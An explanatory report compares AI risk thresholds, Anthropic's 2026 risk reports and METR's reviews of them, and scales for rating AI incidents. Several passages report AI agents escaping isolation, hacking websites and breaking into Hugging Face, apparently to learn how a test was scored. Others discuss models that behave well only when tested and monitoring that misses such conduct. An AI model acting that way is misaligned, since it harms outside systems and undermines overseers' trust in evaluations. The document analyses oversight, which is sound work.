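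In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a version of its framework that added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed much the same danger from its own framework five months earlier. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. For some levels that concern AI research, Google also reviews the case before using the model widely inside the company.

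Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, introduces a second type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports this change and a stronger security standard, but criticises the new governance section as thin and objects that decisions still depend on Google's internal judgement.

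The three companies do not even agree on which dangers need a threshold:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that acts against its developers' wishes | Yes | Under study, with some required safeguards | Yes, combined with AI research |

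### One model under different policies

GPT-6 Astra's rating of Critical, the top level, is based entirely on its ability to attack computers. If Anthropic had built the same model, this ability would not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, because version 3.4 has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic could still have restricted the model under its ordinary rules on use.

Anthropic's earlier policies listed cyber operations as an ability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped them without explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may think they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of harm support this guess. OpenAI counts an attack that does $300 billion of damage as severe harm, but such an attack might not meet Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic risk", which is harm on the scale of an existential threat or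 the destabilisation of global systems.

Labels can also differ where both companies cover the same danger. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a model that outperforms human research scientists or progress at five times the speed of 2024. Anthropic's threshold can be met at twice the speed the company would expect without AI's help. If an advance that once took 20 weeks now took 7, a laboratory could be over Anthropic's threshold, which would be about 10 weeks, and well short of OpenAI's, which would be 4.

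The closest match is in biology, where OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower weapons threshold both concern people with basic technical training. But OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's definition gives no such baseline, and each company decides for itself how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". "Critical" can't be placed above or below "ASL-3" because "Critical" is the top of a scale of abilities and "ASL-3" is a set of precautions.

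### The case against the levels

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic has said that its own thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Moving from levels to "strong arguments" does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide what makes an argument strong. Anthropic says that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to judge the arguments.

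*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in August 2026, when the model was already in its laboratories.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the top scorer could have gained 17 points by adopting what other companies' policies already contained. The grades cover written policies rather than conduct, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. A company may act carefully despite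 having a vague policy, and even a precise policy is of little use if the company changes it under pressure.

Critics have good reason to worry about such changes. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatic acceleration of research. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model that crossed AI R&D-4 to an acceptable level.

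This was the third time that Anthropic had relaxed a requirement as it came close to applying, after it changed the self-copying threshold in 2024 and excluded insiders in 2025. Anthropic explained the first two changes, and it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage before it made the third. It has also added thresholds, including one for AI research in 2024 and one for sabotage in 2026. Still, astronomers could rewrite the Torino descriptions without raising suspicions about their motives, but when a company edits a threshold that its next product might cross, outsiders can't tell whether the change improves the definition or just suits the company.

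### The safeguards that the levels produced

Anthropic defends its safety levels mainly by saying that they changed what it built. It says it developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that making safeguards a condition of launch led a growing company to take them seriously. It would be hard to argue that the terrorism colours or the Doomsday Clock had a similar effect. Outsiders regularly attack Anthropic's classifiers in exchange for rewards.

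It is harder to know what would have happened without the policy. Anthropic might have built classifiers anyway, since a company whose product helped someone make a weapon would face ruin. But when a company has only a general wish to be careful, safety work competes with every other project for staff and computers. A rule that blocks a launch until the classifiers are ready gives the safety team and everyone else the same deadline.

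OpenAI's experience with Astra is mixed evidence of a level's effect. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It links the pause both to signs that Astra might be Critical and to an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Path to Astra* gives only the incident as the reason for the two weeks. The level's effect is clearer in the rule of 7 August that all of Astra's work with tools had to be monitored. OpenAI introduced that rule because of the possible Critical rating.

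OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and some companies now have their own filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since required leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but these laws don't standardize what the safety levels mean.

After weighing the objections, Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They prefer an honest account of what a company can do to a pledge it would break, and they value the regular risk reports Anthropic must now publish. They also warn that other developers may copy the weaker promises without the reports, and that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and assesses its own work.

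The most practical step towards a shared scale so far covers only jailbreaks. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with other companies on a common way to rate them. Such a rating would describe a weakness in a model's safeguards rather than the danger of the model itself, but two companies could test the same jailbreak and compare the results.

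## Anthropic's risk ratings of 2026 and their outside review

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining future AI Safety Levels and began publishing Risk Reports. In each report, it presents an argument about each danger and rates the risk in words such as "very low" or "low". Anthropic assigns these ratings itself, but METR has reviewed parts of the February and August reports. METR agreed with the ratings it examined, though often not with the arguments for them.

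### How the August report arrives at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with four dangers: misaligned AI that does serious harm on purpose, AI that automates research, AI that helps with known chemical or biological weapons, and AI that helps with new ones.

The misalignment rating has the most elaborate argument. Misalignment here means that something in the model's processing is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it on, and could affect what it does. The report separates misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to expect from two unknown kinds. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of tasks, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in conditions so narrow that tests could miss it. The risk from each kind is a product:

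risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in these quantities with words. In shortened form, its eight claims are:

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can do harm covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
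| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats is good enough | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

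The "very unlikely" in claim 3 rests on four weaker findings. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a look at the training Anthropic actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Weak findings can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, if the chance of pervasive misalignment starts at 50% and each finding alone would cut it to 20%, four independent findings would cut it to about 0.4%. But if the same blind spot affects all four, they count as one finding and the chance is still 20%. Such a blind spot could arise if models recognise tests and behave well in them, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

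Anthropic's misalignment rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that the claims still pointed to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The rating therefore rose because of lower confidence rather than a higher central estimate, which readers can't tell from the word alone. Mowshowitz agrees with the change and notes that claim 8 would have required it anyway, since the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

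Mowshowitz is less convinced by claim 5, which depends on Anthropic noticing bad behaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, but only to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had discovered that its filters against such weapons had not been running on some of its traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The people who gave the February rating knew the system best, but they were wrong about whether their own safeguards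 were switched on.

### How people read "very unlikely"

The UN's climate panel also uses words for probabilities, but it defines them. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, and "very likely" a chance above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether people understand the words that way. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each one was meant to convey. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended and varied widely, partly in line with their views on climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the word brought the estimates closer to the definitions. A 2014 study found the same pattern across 24 countries.

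Anthropic's ratings leave even more room for interpretation, because "low" describes expected harm, which combines a probability with an amount of damage. Claims 3 and 6 give an example, assuming that pervasive misalignment would end in catastrophe unless safeguards prevented it. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60% gets a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. A reader who instead takes "very unlikely" to mean 10% gets 4%. Both might call the result "low", although most people would want very different precautions at 4% than at 0.4%.

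Even specialists sometimes use the two ratings inconsistently. METR quotes the February report as calling the risk from automated research "low for the time being", but describes the report's conclusion as "very low". According to ai.rud.is, the rating "stays at" low in August.

### Accepting a rating and rejecting the argument

METR first reviewed Anthropic's risk ratings in a pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one from METR.

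The first full Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and that a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very unlikely. The model had already passed most of the tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in it:

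- **The answers were too coarse.** The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%.
- **Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers.** Five people at first chose something higher. Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
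- **The wording suggested an answer.** A table in the survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **The summary was wrong.** Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR also objected to the logic, arguing that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation. For example, AI could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research.

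METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. But METR had also run its own tests on the model, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR's agreement with the rating is therefore no reason to trust Anthropic's reasoning in a harder case.

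The review's one clear practical result was that Anthropic prepared to correct its account of the survey. METR published two versions of its review, one assessing the original report and one assuming the correction. But the review took from 6 March to 8 May, and by the time it came out, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

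### The October review of misalignment

METR's review of the August misalignment rating was smaller. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments did not change their conclusions.

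The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk really was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also left examples out of the public version that made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

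METR's reason for agreeing with the "low" rating affects how long the rating will last. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor with the same character may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating becomes harder to justify as capabilities improve. Someone who read only that METR agreed would miss this distinction.

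### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research. The worry is that each model will help build the next one faster, until the company's safety work and its staff's understanding of what is happening can no longer keep up.

According to the August report, the policy revisions of April to July 2026 updated this threshold. Mowshowitz describes the new definitions as more detailed, and finds the one for this threshold harder to parse but acceptable.

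As Zinner sets out, a developer can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, which means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. For a doubling to count, three conditions apply:

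- The company must compare its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said on average, in informal polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

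### How close Anthropic was in July

The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but "less than two" suggests a comfortable margin to a reader who knows that two is the threshold.

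In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

This time METR had much better access. From 12 August to 29 October it saw test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, and it interviewed staff. It did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing information.

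A wider study published the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), updates the estimate to cover three more months. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main calculation, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

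METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The size of the speedup therefore depends on the baseline. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, other improvements alone would have raised it to 1.2. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as Anthropic could have expected without AI.

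Outsiders can't do much to settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring about the danger the threshold is supposed to warn of. But METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Asteroid teams, by contrast, can check each other's results because they all work from the same public observations.

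### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and US law requires companies to tell investors about important risks. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and then amended it twice. Zinner compared what the three versions said about automated research:

| Date | What the filing said |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
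| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold |

The last version based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. It also dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

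Anthropic's system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before. A system card is a published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's rating covers one model, while the filing's rating covers the direction of the company's research. But a reader who found only one of the documents could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

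There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic had just admitted that it recognized an acceleration only afterwards. A threshold based on observation alone would probably trigger too late. INES raters must wait for the facts, but they are describing an accident to the public, while Anthropic is supposed to be preparing for what might happen.

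The cost is that nobody outside can check the forecast. As Zinner points out, the filing names no future models and puts neither a size nor a date on the expected acceleration. The redacted evidence also included forecasts that METR had seen. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing its official view, reached a similar conclusion from the public documents. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

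### What the determination changed

The determination had few immediate consequences. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in the filing only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this point to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programmes combined. These plans address a danger mentioned in the filing, that people may lose sight of processes that AI increasingly runs. None of the plans requires Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says of its stricter recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

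Critics had attacked this arrangement before the threshold was met. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, gave the loss of the old commitments to slow or stop as one reason to doubt Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict biological filters and support for a California safety law, and argued that a company can raise standards for the whole industry only if it is among the leaders.

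That reply did not satisfy everyone. On 18 November, the day before the shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while the company "races to build it first". More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026). The sale raised over $81 billion, so the news that the threshold had been met evidently did not deter investors.

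Anthropic's voluntary pause in releases on 30 November went further than its plans for the threshold, but the rating did not oblige the company to start or continue the pause.

### Who should assign the rating

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else and can rate them sooner, because it can test them during training. Outsiders usually have to wait for access and then for permission to publish. METR's reviews of the August report came out 97 and 113 days after the period the report covered. A company may release several models in that time, so a rating that waits for a full outside review can be out of date when it is published.

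The developer also has the most to lose from a high rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic is therefore judging the danger of a development it says it needs to stay competitive.

METR's findings suggest how this conflict can affect a report without anyone lying. The February report counted a missing answer as a reassuring one. The public August report said "less than" two when the private figures were close to two, and it left out examples that made the monitoring look weaker. All three made the risk look smaller. But Anthropic also raised its own misalignment rating when it could have defended the old one, and it disclosed that its biological filters had failed. The amount of bad news in the reports won over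 Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of them.

The reviewer's independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR does have one advantage over accountants, who are paid by the companies they audit. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

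METR's record doesn't settle whether its reviews are independent. It has agreed with Anthropic's ratings, as a captured reviewer would, but in May and October it also published criticisms that Anthropic could have vetoed. By November, Anthropic could only redact METR's reviews, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made.

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Though the access may be similar, METR still works by invitation. A bank, by contrast, can't send its supervisor away, and a national nuclear authority can rate an accident without the plant operator's agreement.

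## Severity ratings for AI incidents

Incident scales rate what AI systems have already done, as INES does for nuclear plants, while capability thresholds and developers' risk ratings describe what a model might do. No AI incident scale has the standing of INES, but researchers, the OECD and several legislatures have drawn up candidates. Most measure harm, so they give a low rating to an event in which safeguards failed but nobody was hurt.

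### A Torino scale for AI threats

After signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development, the particle physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed an AI version of the Torino scale on the website Science 2.0. His scale rates threats, such as the loss of trust in news or a superintelligence with its own goals, rather than events.

Dorigo gives each threat one of five likelihoods over a period such as 10 or 30 years, from "very low" (0.01% or less) to "very high" (50% or more). Each threat also has one of three severities, and the two together produce an index:

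| Severity | Meaning | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Effects stay within a region or a closed system | 0 to 4 |
| Medium | Major disruption of society or the environment | 4 (very low likelihood) to 8 (high likelihood) |
| High | A threat to humanity's existence | 9 if the likelihood is very low, otherwise 10 |

On the original Torino scale, an asteroid that could end civilisation rates 0 if its chance of hitting the Earth is effectively zero. Dorigo's index gives an existential threat at least a 9, however unlikely. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction therefore outranks a 40% chance of major social disruption, which gets an 8. Dorigo wants to direct attention to the threats with the largest product of likelihood and severity, but this ranking does so only if extinction is at least 400 million times as bad as the disruption.

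Dorigo calls the likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and warns against using the index to allocate resources. The index is meant to start a discussion, and people who disagree about a number at least have to explain why.

### From hazard to disaster

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates the severity of actual events in words instead of numbers. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions for an incident report and kept 29. Seven are mandatory, including one on severity, for which the main choices are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

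The definitions come from OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). In shortened form:

- **An incident** is an event in which AI directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment.
- **A serious incident** involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms.
- **A disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.
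- **A hazard** could plausibly lead to an incident, and **a serious hazard** to a serious incident or a disaster.

None of these definitions has a numerical cut-off. Whether an event is a disaster also depends on where it happens, since a week without power might overwhelm a small island but not a large country.

The list ranks every actual harm above every potential one. A chatbot recipe that gives one person food poisoning is an incident, which ranks above the serious hazard of an AI system coming within a minute of shutting down a national power grid. INES also caps the rating of a near miss, but at level 3, which is above its ratings for minor harm.

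Anyone, including the company that built the system, can submit a report under the OECD's framework, so some ratings will be self-assigned. The severity question accepts more than one answer, so a cautious reporter can tick both "incident" and "serious hazard".

### Scores for 13 kinds of harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of more incidents than people could easily rate by hand. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, all from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of voluntary reports. The model scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each kind of harm. The tracker originally used ten kinds, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, according to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. It has since added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and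 epistemic harm, which is roughly damage to people's ability to know what is true.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version in which the model first summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms. It then scored each harm in a separate step, using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. It also wrote a short reason for each score so that people could trace errors.

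Spot checks suggested that the model's severity score differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. These gaps were more common for harms that depend on wording, such as discrimination, than for harms that people can count. Two points is a large error on a five-level scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the article with the evidence.

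A language model can also estimate the amount of harm instead of choosing a severity level. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) has the model give a lower and an upper bound, for example on the number of people harmed. A wide range shows that a report reveals little about the harm, while a single rating of 3 looks the same whether it is based on a court record or a rumour. The paper treats the agreement between human raters as the most that can be expected of the model. It disregards one case of perfect agreement between a model and a human because the labels might have leaked during the rating.

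The tracker's scores are ordinal, and Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so adding up an incident's scores would produce a meaningless number. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 of the incidents and keeps the kinds of harm separate. Its data also distinguish between direct harm, indirect harm and harm only inferred from the reports, a distinction that a chart showing a single score omits.

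The tracker rates one incident at a time, so it misses harm, such as job losses, that builds up across many events. The voluntary reports are also a biased sample, so severe scores could rise because AI is doing more damage or because people are reporting more of it.

### Where "catastrophic" begins

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) rates future harm on a scale with the same origins. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued.

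This result depends heavily on the cut-offs. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set very different ones for their six Harm Severity Levels:

| Level | Delphi study: people | Delphi study: financial loss | Harm Severity Levels: deaths | Harm Severity Levels: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
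| 2 | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | 20 or more | $200 million or more |
| 3 | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | 700 or more | $7 billion or more |
| 4 | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more (probably a misprint for $400 billion) |
| 5 | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more |
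| 6 | – | – | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more |

The Delphi study's scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but people who tested the questionnaire thought this was too low, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the gap because a sixth level would have made the questionnaire harder to answer.

Even after the change, the Delphi study puts a loss of $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Wisakanto and colleagues use about $10 million per death for most of their levels. An AI accident that cost $166 billion, the estimated cost of Fukushima, would be catastrophic in the Delphi study but only level 3 on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, if $400 billion is the intended cut-off for level 4.

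Saeri and colleagues warn that the cut-offs for different harms may not match, and that experts may have concentrated on the harm they found easiest to quantify. An expert who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore have been thinking of a very expensive failure rather than a million deaths.

Wisakanto and colleagues took their cut-offs from a formula based on Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. They start with 21 and multiply by the next number in the sequence at each step:

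- 21
- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

When rounded, these numbers are the death tolls at which levels 2 to 6 begin. The steps between levels therefore grow, and level 6 begins at about 140 times as many deaths as level 5. The researchers think this suits the way AI harms can cascade through society. But they chose the starting point to produce practical levels, so the thresholds are less a result of the formula than they appear.

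The table's other columns convert these deaths into money, jobs and other kinds of harm, and contain at least two likely misprints. At $10 million per death, level 4 should begin at $400 billion, not the printed $40 billion, and elsewhere the paper gives losses of $500 billion as an example of that level. The threshold for job losses is 12 million people out of work for a year at level 4, but only 15,000 at level 5.

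The framework then combines each severity with a likelihood to get a risk level from 0 to 9. This can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one, a fault that Cox found in risk matrices. A 50% chance of 600 deaths, or 300 expected deaths, gets a 5, while a one-in-50-million chance of 500 million deaths, or 10 expected deaths, gets a 6. Someone who thinks the collapse of civilisation is far worse than the sum of its deaths could defend this order, but the risk level alone doesn't show that anyone has made that judgement.

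Like "catastrophic", "severe" has no standard definition. It begins at about 100 deaths in the Delphi study and at 700 on the Harm Severity Levels, while OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was safe. They had to write their own, which was more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion in economic damage.

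### Legal thresholds

A law that requires companies to report incidents needs a single threshold, which works like a scale with one step. California's threshold is the "critical safety incident", a term New York and Illinois also use. California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the same figures for New York's law.

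*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that under California's law, most events count as incidents only if they cause harm. Stealing a model's weights, for instance, counts only if harm follows. The exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls. This can count even if it harms nobody, but it must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

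The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", in which an AI system leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's better-known risk tiers, from minimal to unacceptable, rate uses of AI and not events.

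California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but exclude many harms. Gomez and colleagues imagine a security breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet meets neither the casualty nor the damage threshold. The EU's wording could cover more cases, but a developer would first have to work out which laws protect fundamental rights, what would violate each one, and how a violation would show up in its own data.

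The EU's rules for computer failures in finance are a compromise between the two. They use several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and a cost of €100,000. Financial firms must also count related failures with the same cause together, so several small losses can add up to cross a threshold.

### Rating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

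The ratings in this table are an illustration and not official. They assume that nobody was hurt, that no large amount of personal data leaked, and that the investigation and repairs cost $5 million:

| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dorigo's index | At most 4 | The effects stayed within a few companies' systems |
| OECD | Incident, serious hazard or both | The break-in harmed a company, and something worse could plausibly have followed |
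| Delphi study's cut-offs | 3 for financial loss, 1 for physical harm | The cost was between $1 million and $100 million |
| Harm Severity Levels | Below level 1 | Nobody died, and the damage was under $10 million |
| Thresholds for deaths and damage in California and New York | Not met | There were no casualties, and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| EU "serious incident" | Probably not met | The harm to property was probably not serious |

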